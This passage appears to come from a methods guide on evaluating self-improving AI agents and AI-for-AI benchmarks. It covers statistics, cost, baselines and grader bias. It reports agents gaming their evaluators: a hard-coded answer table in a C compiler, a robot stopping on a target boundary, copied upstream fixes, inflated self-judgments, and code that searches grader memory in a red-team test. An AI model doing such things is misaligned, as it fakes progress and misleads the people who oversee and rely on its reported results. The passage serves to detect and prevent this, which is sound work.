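The strict rule cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero. However, simply keeping the best candidate led to an equally good final program, apparently because later real improvements made up for the false acceptances. Someone who wants only a good program may therefore not need the strict rule, but anyone claiming 13 successive improvements does, because without it an average of two or three of the 13 were not improvements.

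Using REUSE for coding agents would take a lot of computing. At the Polyglot rate, testing one candidate on 2,000 tasks would take about 30 million tokens, nearly as many as the Hyperagents system uses to write 100 modifications. The usual diagnosis step would also have to change, because the guarantee fails if the improver reads logs from the evaluation tasks.

### What five runs can show

When a study compares two methods over a few runs, the number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice, takes pairs of results, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. With five pairs, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of plus and minus signs. If the methods are equally good, each pattern is equally likely, so the probability that one particular method wins all five pairs is 1/32. A two-sided test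 doubles this to 0.0625, so an exact two-sided test on five pairs cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the difference.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported p < 0.05 for their main comparisons, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs, a p-value that low implies either a one-sided test, whose smallest possible p-value is 0.031, or a normal approximation, which gives 0.043 when all five differences favor the same method. A one-sided test is acceptable if the researcher chose the direction beforehand, and a paper should say so. The approximation is a poor choice for five pairs because the exact p-value is easy to compute.

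The doubt about the test doesn't matter much here, because the two groups' results don't overlap. The five runs with transferred hyperagents gave imp@50 values from 0.54 to 0.63, and the five with the initial one gave 0.00 to 0.13. A test for unpaired groups also suits these runs better, since nothing links a particular run in one group to a particular run in the other. There are 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, and only two of them put the five highest results in the same group, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008.

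| Runs per method | Smallest two-sided p, paired | Smallest two-sided p, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

Pairing is still a good idea when the pairs are real, for instance when two improvers start from the same agent. But the paired test needs at least six pairs, and more if some pairs may go against the overall result.

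Confidence intervals have a similar limit. A bootstrap interval for a median comes from resampling the observed runs, so it cannot extend beyond the lowest and highest of them. For five independent runs, the range from lowest to highest contains the true median 94% of the time, so a "95% interval" is at least slightly too narrow.

### Units of cost

An agent can also score higher because it uses more computing. Imp@k limits the number of attempts but not how much computing each one uses. The initial hyperagent makes a single model call per task, but its descendants may make many. Some evolved paper reviewers work in several stages with checklists and decision rules, which presumably takes more tokens.

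Zhang and colleagues estimate that 100 iterations on paper review and robotics take 83.6 million tokens, with 33 million for writing modifications and 50.6 million for evaluating the results. They calculate the evaluation figure by multiplying a fixed number of tokens per evaluation by 100. This figure would be the same whether an agent made one call per task or five, so it is useful for planning a run but not for comparing agents.

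No unit makes a comparison fair in every respect.

| Same limit on | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Attempts or steps | Number and length of model calls in each one |
| Model calls | Length of each prompt and reply |
| Tokens | Price of the model, mix of input and output, cost of running programs |
| Dollars | Prices and discounts on the day |
| Hours | Amount of parallel work, speed of the provider's servers |

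Dollars are usually the best single measure of computing use because they cover both the model and the programs the agent runs. Researchers should also record tokens so others can recalculate the cost when prices change.

#### Shorter prompts and more steps

In the AIDE² audit, each run could cost up to $5 on ALE-Bench or MLE-Bench and up to $15 on WeatherBench 2. With the number of tasks and repetitions that Srikanth and colleagues used, auditing one agent on all three benchmarks costs at most $875.

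The starting agent's prompts grow with its history, so each step costs more than the last. Suppose that input costs $0.50 per million tokens, every step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, and other expenses are one cent per step. The 90th prompt is 180,000 tokens long, and by then the agent has spent its $5. An agent that sends a 4,000-token summary instead pays 1.2 cents per step and can take 416 steps. (Real providers often charge less for repeated text, which would narrow the gap.)

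This is a real improvement, since the second agent does more research for the same money, but it would not show up if both agents were limited to the same number of steps. FML-Bench limited each run to 100 steps, so the evolved agents' gains there cannot come from being able to afford more steps. Shorter prompts may still have helped in other ways. In five FML-Bench runs, the starting agent's prompt outgrew the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once) and the run ended early.

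By the end of a run, the evolved agents' prompts were 2.6 to 5.7 times smaller than AIDE-human's on three of the benchmarks and 13 to 14 times smaller on WeatherBench 2. Smaller prompts cost less, so some of the evolved agents' lead over AIDE-human may come from the choice of a dollar limit.

### Rivals with the same budget

To test whether a gain required self-improvement, a researcher can spend the same resources on a simpler method. Chen and colleagues give three examples: taking the best of N attempts, running a fixed improver for the same number of proposals, and giving the initial system a larger search.

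Best-of-N is the natural baseline for the product claim. Suppose the initial agent solves 30% of tasks at $0.30 each and the evolved agent solves 45% at $0.90 each. For $0.90, the initial agent can attempt each task three times and submit the attempt that does best on tests it wrote. If this raises its score to 41%, only 4 of the 15 points gained come from a better harness. The initial agent must choose which attempt to submit without access to the hidden tests, or it would be solving an easier problem than the evolved agent.

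Comparing against a larger search by the initial agent is fair only if that agent can use the extra money. When Srikanth and colleagues raised the spending limit on ALE-Bench to $20, 48 of the initial agent's runs ended early because the prompt no longer fit in the context window. A better baseline would start a new search whenever this happened and submit the best result from all the searches.

A claim about the process requires a comparison with a fixed improver given the same computing budget for the whole run. Allowing both the same number of proposals is fair only if the proposals use about the same number of tokens. In the mathematics-grading experiment, one iteration takes an estimated 0.33 million tokens for the modification and 0.11 million for the evaluation. If a transferred improver used twice as many tokens per modification, its 50 iterations would take 38.5 million tokens, enough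 for the initial improver to make 87 attempts. Those extra attempts would probably not close a gap of 0.63, but they could easily matter if the difference were 2 or 3 points.

Papers are often vague about whether the improvers they compare had matched budgets. Two coders independently classified the improver comparisons for the audit by Chen and colleagues. They disagreed on 16 comparisons, eight of them only over whether the paper stated a matched budget.

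### Changes of base model

A new base model can raise a score more than any change to the harness, so if an experiment changes both, readers can't tell which one helped. In DGM's Polyglot results, the evolved harness added 16.5 points with o3-mini but only 1.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparing the initial harness with o3-mini (14.2%) to the evolved harness with Claude (33.3%) gives a difference of 19.1 points, which someone might wrongly credit entirely to self-improvement. Because the harness's effect depends on the model, papers that report changes to both should include scores for all four combinations.

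The model can also change by accident. A provider may update it under the same name, or the agent may edit a setting that controls which model it calls or how much reasoning that model does. It is safest to request an exact model version, keep these settings where the agent cannot edit them, and log the model and settings for every call.

Changing the model on purpose is useful, as long as every agent in the comparison gets the same one. Srikanth and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro on WeatherBench 2 and GPT-5.4 on FML-Bench, although the agents had evolved with Gemini 3 Flash. Comparisons between agents within each benchmark are still fair, but gains on different benchmarks are not directly comparable because both the model and the tasks differ.

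Which model looks best can depend on whether the limit is set in dollars or steps. Within AIDE²'s dollar limits, Gemini 3 Flash matched or slightly beat more expensive models on the selection tasks, presumably because it could take more steps for the same money. A limit on steps might well have favoured the stronger models.

Both arms of a comparison between improvers should use the same model to write the modifications and the same model to solve the tasks. To find out whether an improver gain depends on the model that writes the modifications, a researcher can repeat the whole comparison with a different one. In the STOP experiments, this showed a gain with GPT-4 but not with two weaker models.

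## Ruling out errors in the evaluator and gaming by the agent

Fresh tasks and repeated runs help rule out luck, but they don't correct consistent errors in the evaluator. A self-improvement loop keeps whatever scores highest, and an edit can raise the score either by improving the agent or by exploiting one of those errors. Unlike a lucky score, an exploit keeps working on repeated runs, and the agent's descendants inherit it.

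Chen and colleagues describe a robotics study by Jiaming Wang in which the loop accepted a new skill only if it passed several tests, including one on a held-out task. The evaluator used a spherical boundary to judge whether the robot had reached its target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary. In 123 rounds, the robot never completed the task the skills were meant for.

An agent can game its evaluator without anyone intending it. If one edit fixes a real fault and adds 2 points, and another exploits a flaw in the tests and adds 5, the loop will select the exploit. *Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) documents a case in which an agent scored highly on a check for hallucination, where a model makes things up, without fixing the underlying fault. This happened more often when the agent could see the checking functions. Hiding them is worthwhile, but a loop can still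 find a flaw by trial and error because it receives the scores.

### How often a visible gain is not a real one

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², measured how common the problem is. The agents they tested rewrote other programs, not their own harnesses, so "self-improving" is a loose description. But like self-improvement loops, the agents kept and built on whatever raised a visible score.

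| | GPU kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43 from KernelBench | 10 from ALE-Bench |
| Visible score | Speed of the kernel by itself | Score on a few test cases |
| Real objective | Speed of training a whole model that uses the kernel | Score on the full hidden set of cases |
| Visible gain without a real gain | 73.8% | 46.8% |

The agents used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5, and each run had 100 steps. No model was consistently the worst. In the standard configuration, Claude had the highest rate on kernels (84.0%) and the lowest on algorithms (33.3%).

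Longer searches made the problem worse. The gap between the share of kernel tasks with a visible speedup and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Most of the legitimate gains apparently came early. If the evaluator is flawed, imp@50 is therefore likely to be more inflated than imp@10.

These rates include some innocent failures. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, making it 1.5 times as fast speeds up training by only 0.7%. Measurement noise could easily hide that gain, and the study would then count the result as reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues used a different definition of reward hacking when they found a falling rate along the AIDE² chain, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

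The other four configurations used a remedy called retrospection, which prompts the model to review its history of edits and scores and judge whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. Doing this after a random 15% of steps cut the rate on kernels from 78.5% to 61.5%, but doing it after 10% or 20% of steps did not help. There is no obvious reason for that pattern, so the reduction may not be reproducible. Doing it after every new best score cut the rate on kernels to 59.1% but raised it on algorithms from 44.1% to 64.8%. Retrospection does not change how solutions are scored, so an exploit can still raise the score.

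#### Longer and harder tasks

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) examined how the gap depends on task length. Agents had to build 30 complete programs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature alone, while the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query.

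Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew with program length. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

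The gap also depends on difficulty. When Zhao and colleagues added combined-feature tests to the visible set, the gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. Deliberate exploits were rare, and part of the gap measures lack of skill, since a model that can't make features work together will pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones without exploiting anything.

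One search for a C compiler produced a blatant exploit. An early version was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version stored the expected outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

### A final grader with the same bias

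Many tasks have no automatic test, so a language model grades the results. Held-out tasks don't protect against a grader that overrates a certain style of answer on every task.

Chen and colleagues express this as a formula. Let $b$ be the amount by which the grader inside the loop systematically overrates an agent, and let $\lambda$ be the extent to which the final grader shares that error. On average,

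$$\text{audited gain}-\text{true gain}=\lambda\,(b_{\text{final}}-b_{\text{start}})$$

$\lambda$ is 1 if the same model grades the same way both times, and 0 if the final grader's errors are unrelated to the first grader's.

Suppose a loop improves an agent that answers programming questions, and the grader overrates confident answers. The true share of good answers rises from 0.50 to 0.52, but the answers also become more confident, so the grader's overrating rises from 0.06 to 0.20. On entirely new questions, the share that the same grader marks as good rises from 0.56 to 0.72, which is eight times the true gain. A grader with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 would show a gain of 0.09. Using ten times as many questions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

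A constant grader bias would cancel out of the measured gain, but selection tends to make the bias grow. The bias can also distort a same-start comparison. If the later improver is better at producing answers that the grader overrates, the comparison will show an improver gain even if its agents are no better.

#### More accepted answers, no more correct ones

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that training a model on its own judgments can raise its score without making its answers more correct. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. On 1,319 separate test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that matched the correct answer stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers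 instead, the gap between the two shares did not grow, so the judge's reward caused it to grow in the first experiment.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed reasoning. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so the largest possible gap shrinks as accuracy rises. In versions that allowed reasoning, the models started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. With another model, Gemma, the effect appeared in only three of five runs.

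*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a similar result. In one setting, a judge's acceptance of held-out answers rose from 0.57 to 0.91, but the model's most likely answers did not become detectably more accurate. Randomly sampled answers did become more accurate in the two settings where the researchers checked, so the conclusion can depend on how an evaluator samples answers.

One remedy is to use a judge from another developer. Zhou gave the same answers to several other judges. For each one, the rise in accepted wrong answers divided by the rise for the model's own judge gives a rough estimate of $\lambda$.

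| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training | Rise relative to own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (own judge) | 65% | 91% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.35 |
| Qwen, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.45 |

A different developer's model helped, but no judge came close to zero. Requiring all three to agree was hardly better than using Llama alone.

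Changing the procedure worked much better than changing the model. When the judge had to write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was merely told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72%. The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that is easy to compare, so it is harder to apply to code.

In a coding test, a model wrote 16 programs per problem and a judge picked one, much as a self-improvement loop selects among agents. As the number of candidates increased from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden unit tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. Having a larger judge write its own solution first reduced the gap at 16 candidates from 0.38 to 0.23. The same step slightly widened the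 gap for the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

### An evaluator that changes during the run

Some systems can also edit their evaluator. Suppose an agent scores 0.60 in round 5, the loop replaces the grader in round 8, and a descendant scores 0.75 in round 10. The agent may have improved, or the new grader may be more lenient. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, 14 of the 90 studies let the system change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those reported no fixed outside reference for the changes.

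Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, present a system that changes its evaluators on purpose. Their reason is that tasks such as writing proofs have no automatic test, so a better grader could guide the search better. The system handles each change as follows:

1. It freezes one grader for a stretch of the run, and that grader scores every agent.
2. It tests rival graders on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with human grades or other known outcomes.
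3. At the end of the stretch, it replaces the grader only if a rival does better on the anchor.
4. It then deletes every score that depended on the old grader, and rescores saved outputs when the search returns to them.

The anchor puts all the graders on one scale, with some error. If each grader's measured score may be off by up to 3 points, a replacement could be up to 6 points worse than the grader it replaces.

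An anchor also tests graders only on the kind of work it contains. A paper reviewer from the baseline system accepted AI-generated papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting AI-generated papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarding new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-generated and human-written papers at similar rates. The method assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, which nobody had established.

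#### The system's own grader on the panel

As Chen and colleagues point out, a fixed reference makes the graders comparable, but not the work they grade. This matters for the final proof-writing agents. Three graders scored their proofs out of 7, and one grader came from the same run as the best agent. The last column below can be calculated from the other two because each grader scored every proof.

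| Proof-writing agent | All three graders | Without the run's own grader | Own grader alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, best agent | 4.33 | 4.03 | 4.93 |
| IMO25, designed by people | 4.07 | 4.08 | 4.05 |
| Baseline loop with a fixed grader | 3.73 | 3.60 | 3.99 |

The evolved agent's lead over the human-designed agent disappears without the system's own grader. That grader scored the evolved agent's proofs about 0.9 points higher than the other two graders did, but agreed with them about IMO25. It may share a bias with the agent, or the proofs may have real merit that the other graders missed, since the system's grader matched human grades best on the anchor. Human grading of these proofs would show which explanation is right. Even the original lead was weak evidence, because the standard errors were about 0.4 points.

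The system's coding result doesn't have this weakness. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, its best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, versus 75.0% for the baseline. An evolved code reviewer helped guide the search, but the benchmark's own tests determined the final scores.

#### Old scores after the tests change

Step 4 of the procedure matters even when people, rather than the system, change the evaluator. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models optimise programs that check permissions. Some programs saved time by storing a permission and reusing it until its version number changed, which was safe under the original rules. The researchers then introduced permissions that someone could revoke without changing that number, and added tests for this case.

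In 22 of 48 runs, selecting programs by their stored scores kept an unsafe one in use, although the archive always contained a correct one. Rescoring the archive under the new tests removed all 22 failures. Three of the 48 programs were still unsafe on a separate set of tests, because rescoring can only find faults that the current tests cover.

### Checks to run

Hidden tests are the first defence, and they should test features in combination instead of repeating the visible tests with new numbers. They will not catch a copied solution, because a correct patch passes whether or not the agent wrote it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes agents that downloaded a published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Such a patch is not evidence that the agent can find a fix itself. The evaluator should block network access, remove later versions of the code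 from the agent's copy and search the logs for attempts to obtain a solution.

The next check is to run the product as its users would, including with inputs that the tests leave out. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that passed a standard suite of over 900 programs. The suite tests only whether valid programs work, and Zhao and colleagues found that the compiler also accepted invalid ones, such as programs that call a function with too many arguments.

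If a model does the grading, the evaluator needs to validate it on outputs made *after* optimisation. A grader that did well on the starting agent's answers may do badly on the final agent's. The procedure is:

1. Collect outputs from the starting and final agents on held-out tasks.
2. Get correct verdicts from a source whose errors are unrelated to the grader's, such as running the code or asking experts.
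3. For each agent, calculate the share of good outputs that the grader accepts, $t$, and the share of bad outputs that it accepts, $f$.
4. Compare these shares between the two agents.

With 100 bad outputs from each agent, a rise in $f$ from 65% to 91% would be obvious. A rise from 48% to 57% would be only 1.3 standard errors, so detecting a bias that small takes several hundred bad outputs from each agent.

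In principle, the evaluator can correct for a known bias. If the grader accepts a share $p$ of all outputs, the true share of good ones is

$$\frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

But in Zhou's experiment, $t-f$ for the model's own judge fell from 0.31 to 0.06. With a gap of 0.06, an error of 0.01 in $p$ changes the corrected result by about 0.17, so the correction is useless and the study needs another grader. If the system's own grader is part of a panel, the paper should report the results with and without it.

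Finally, someone should read the accepted code changes. Warning signs include stored answers, special cases for particular tasks, and edits to logging, timing or scoring code. Reading the changes also shows whether a feature works as described. For example, DGM's best SWE-bench agent has a check meant to reject patches that change only test files. The code in *Darwin Godel Machine* recognises a test file only if its path starts with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. The path `package/tests/test_parser.py` meets none of these conditions, so the agent would accept a patch that changed only that file and log it as a valid change to the source code.

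## Ready-made benchmarks of AI agents improving AI systems

A team without its own self-improvement loop can test a model on a benchmark whose tasks are to improve an AI system. The team supplies the agent, which acts as the improver, and the benchmark supplies the starting system, the budget and the final evaluation. All agents start from the same files, so comparing two of them is close to a same-start comparison, except that neither agent made the other.

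The main examples date from the second half of 2026. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose only the training data, while *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets them rewrite the training code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests only the choice of experiments. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers most stages of building an agent, as does Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* on a smaller scale. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which the agent can improve itself.

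| Benchmark | Developers | What the agent produces | Budget per run | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSIBench-Data | Meng and colleagues | Training data and a few permitted settings | 16 hours, $500 for training | New run on the tasks that guided the search |
| AI4AI-Bench | Chi and colleagues | New training code for a research project | 4 hours to write it, up to 12 to run it | A metric that the agent cannot run |
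| TasteVal | Jaffe and Sherburn | Descriptions of experiments, which a fixed coding agent carries out | 40 hours on one H100 GPU | Hidden test set |
| Singularity-Bench | Zhou and colleagues | Training, serving and agent software | 4 to 12 hours per task | Mostly private tests, with human-built software for comparison |
| Vals RSI Index | Vals AI | A compressor, a training program, a harness or a tuned model | 12 to 30 hours per task | Hidden tests, except for the compressor |
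| RSI-Env | Qu and colleagues | New versions of a harness and model, which can be the agent's own | Ten rounds of 3 hours | Four benchmarks, run outside the agent's control |

Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret to avoid contamination, and the Vals index is proprietary, so other teams can read both sets of results but can't run the tests themselves.

### Beating what people built

Singularity-Bench has six tasks: training a small language model from scratch, preparing a model for reinforcement learning, training a coding agent, serving a 320-billion-parameter model, writing a coding harness, and managing a cluster that runs 28 models. For each task, Zhou and colleagues divide the agent's score by that of a human-built system on the same hardware, inverting the ratio when a lower score is better. The Singularity-Index is the average of the six ratios, with a failed task counted as zero.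 Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has ratios of 1.11, 1.82, 0.99, 1.41, 1.07 and 1.11, which average 1.25.

| Agent | Index | Tasks won against the human-built system | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 1.251 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 0.968 | 3 | 0 |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 0.802 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 0.697 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 0.656 | 0 | 0 |
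| Kimi K3, Codex | 0.624 | 0 | 1 |
| MiniMax M3, Claude Code | 0.607 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K3, Claude Code | 0.599 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 0.487 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3, Codex | 0.373 | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M3, Codex | 0.223 | 0 | 2 |

This is good evidence for the product claim, since Opus 5.5 matched or beat mature human-built software on every task. The size of the index is less informative, because the ratios have no upper limit and the 1.82 for preparing a model accounts for more than half of the index's lead over 1.0. On the harness task, the one closest to a self-improving coding agent, Opus 5.5 scored 0.468 and Claude Code 0.438. Each fixed bug is worth 0.067, so one fewer fix would have put Opus 5.5 behind.

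The main table also relies on one run per task, using around 350 GPU-hours per agent. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the serving task at other reasoning-effort settings, Opus 5.5 beat the human-built system at medium, extra-high and maximum effort but not at low or high. Some of that variation is probably luck in how each search unfolded, so the benchmark provides little evidence that its results are repeatable.

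Chi and colleagues compare each submission with the research project's existing algorithm, run under the same conditions. They score the result on a scale where 0 is an uninformative model, 0.1 is the existing algorithm and 1.0 is the best possible value of the metric. Six systems, in 29 configurations, averaged 0.166 over ten projects. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which is a sixth of the way from the existing algorithms to the best possible value.

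The optimum is often unreachable, so these scores look worse than they are. On one project, a score of 1.0 would require a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a competitive-programming benchmark. But two of the ten projects supply much of the gain, and the other eight average only about 0.12. In one of the two, an agent had to improve reinforcement learning on puzzles. The submissions with perfect scores generated puzzles, worked out the best move at each step and trained the model to imitate those moves.

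Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 altered only how the run was carried out, such as its length, its learning rate or which checkpoint to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through the loss, the update rule, the training signal or the data. Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the changes themselves. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the share of submissions with such changes from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

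Benchmarks that run agent-written code during grading need strong isolation. Zhou and colleagues instructed agents to attack Harbor, an evaluation framework that RSIBench-Data and RSI-Env use. In one successful attack, the submitted code searched the grader's memory for the answers. An extension called Breakwater stopped all the attacks they report. Its protections include running submissions in a separate restricted container, killing leftover processes and keeping logs where the agent can't edit them.

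### Using feedback within a run

In RSIBench-Data, the agent builds a training set, receives the trained model's scores and logs, and tries again. Each attempt starts from the same base model, so only what the agent has learned carries over. Meng and colleagues tested four agents on six benchmarks. In 20 of the 24 agent-benchmark pairs, the model the agent finally chose beat the base model. Opus 4.8 did best on SWE-bench Verified, raising the score from 12% to 46%.

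The paper's main finding is that agents don't improve consistently from feedback. In 23 settings the agent kept going after reaching its best score. Its last attempt scored lower in 18 of these (78.26%) and tied in the other five. No last attempt could have scored higher, because each was compared with the best score of its whole run. The agents used a median of 6.6 of their 16 hours, so most apparently chose to stop. An agent that stops after failing to beat its best score will usually end below it, even if it uses feedback well.

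The more favourable statistic has a similar problem. A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 settings (58.33%), but, as in a null loop, this can happen without real improvement. Runs had between 2 and 15 valid attempts, with a median of 4.5, so chance alone would put the best score on a later attempt in about 16 to 20 settings, ignoring ties.

Individual runs are more informative. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%, a change far too large to be luck. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the score of the same agent's best model fell from 64% to 52% when Meng and colleagues evaluated it again. This second evaluation, too, used the same tasks as the search, so it is not a held-out test.

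### Newer models as improvers

Jaffe and Sherburn measure improvers by the computing time they need to reach a given score. The model under test proposes an experiment, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the report and proposes another. 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt on each of the eight tasks became the baseline. If the baseline took 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model has a *compute multiplier* of 2. When the two runs end at different scores, the comparison uses the lower final score.

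Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison somewhat favours the experts because it uses the average of six model runs per task but the best human attempt. The result also depends on having a clear score to aim for. On four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant.

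The models were worse than the experts at allowing for noise. The experts with the strongest results measured the variation between repeated runs in their first experiment and later ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An improver that rarely repeats experiments will accept many of the false gains that a null loop produces.

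The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3 months. All the models had the same starting points and budgets, so this is good evidence that later models are better at choosing experiments. But their final scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so the apparent acceleration depends on the scale used to measure progress. The gains are also not evidence of recursion, because companies built each new model with human researchers and more computing power, and the benchmark can't separate those contributions from the previous model's.

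The newest scores come from Vals AI, which has tested 27 models on four tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting system, 0.5 matches a reference result, such as a published one, and 1 is the theoretical best. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 lead with averages of about 0.38 and 0.37, while Gemini 4 Argon averages about 0.31 and GPT-6 Astra about 0.27. In the task that required training an existing model further, only seven of the 27 raised that model's score. One of the seven, Fable 5.1, rejected the two versions it had trained and submitted the original weights with better prompts.

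Newer models were not reliably better on the harness task, in which agents had to improve a harness for a small model that grades web apps. The score is the small model's agreement with reference grades. GPT-6 Sol reached 81.5%, but Opus 5.5 reached 74.0%, below the much older Opus 4.5 (78.4%), and GPT-6 Astra scored 10 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Vals AI evaluated each finished harness three times but lists only one search per model, so luck may explain part of this. Still, a team whose loop rewrites harnesses should give this task more weight than the overall index.

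### When the improved system takes over

Most of these benchmarks stop after one step, in which an agent improves an AI system and the evaluator scores the result. They don't test whether the improved system is better at improving AI systems, and often it couldn't do that at all. The models in AI4AI-Bench, for instance, include an image generator. A better training algorithm might still help produce a better agent, but testing that would require using the algorithm to train the agent's own model.

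Other benchmarks accept a complete self-improvement loop but mainly test the agent it produces. *SelfImprove-Bench* does this with games and *RecurSciBench* with scientific modelling. *RecurSciBench* compared 24 evolved versions of four systems with their initial versions on 20 separate tasks. Half of the evolved versions did worse overall, and the changes ranged from −3.3% to +2.6%, roughly as expected if evolution had no general effect. One version of the Hyperagents system had stored a rule to submit the simplest of several nearly tied models. In two of three runs on a task about predicting carbon dioxide flux from the weather, this rule led it to submit historical averages that ignored the weather.

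Meng and colleagues tried something closer to self-improvement by having an agent based on Kimi K2.6 prepare training data for Kimi K2.6. The trained model's score on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 8% to 22% over the attempts, but the untrained model scored 33%. The 22% came from a deliberate test in which training barely changed the model, so the score should have been close to 33%. The gap is about 1.8 standard errors and could be due to chance or to a fault in how the service ran trained models. Such a fault would have lowered the scores from the other attempts too.

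In RSI-Env, the agent starts as Qwen3.8-27B with a minimal harness and may change both. Each new version that runs properly becomes the agent for the next round, whatever its score, so the final results are free of the selection effects that inflate development scores. Qu and colleagues gave the agent either no particular goal or a broad one, and always told it to preserve its other abilities. These are the scores, in percent, after one run for each goal.

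| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| None specified | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Tool use | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |

All three runs with a specific goal improved on a benchmark of the intended kind, though the tool-use gain was only two tasks out of 89. Every run also scored lower on at least one benchmark. The knowledge run gained 6 points on SimpleQA's factual questions but lost 12 on GPQA Diamond, so reporting only the target benchmark would have been misleading.

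The knowledge run is also the paper's example of sustained recursive improvement. The initial system rewrote its harness, which raised SimpleQA from 82% to 85%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88%. This supports accumulation over two steps, although each step gained only 15 of 500 questions. It doesn't show improver gain, because the initial system was never used to improve the 85% version and might have added the same 3 points.

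Comparing the self-improving runs with runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra made the changes is also inconclusive. Every run had 30 hours available, but in the runs without benchmark feedback, the self-improving system used 25 to 29 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol used just over one, and GPT-6 Astra used four to seven.

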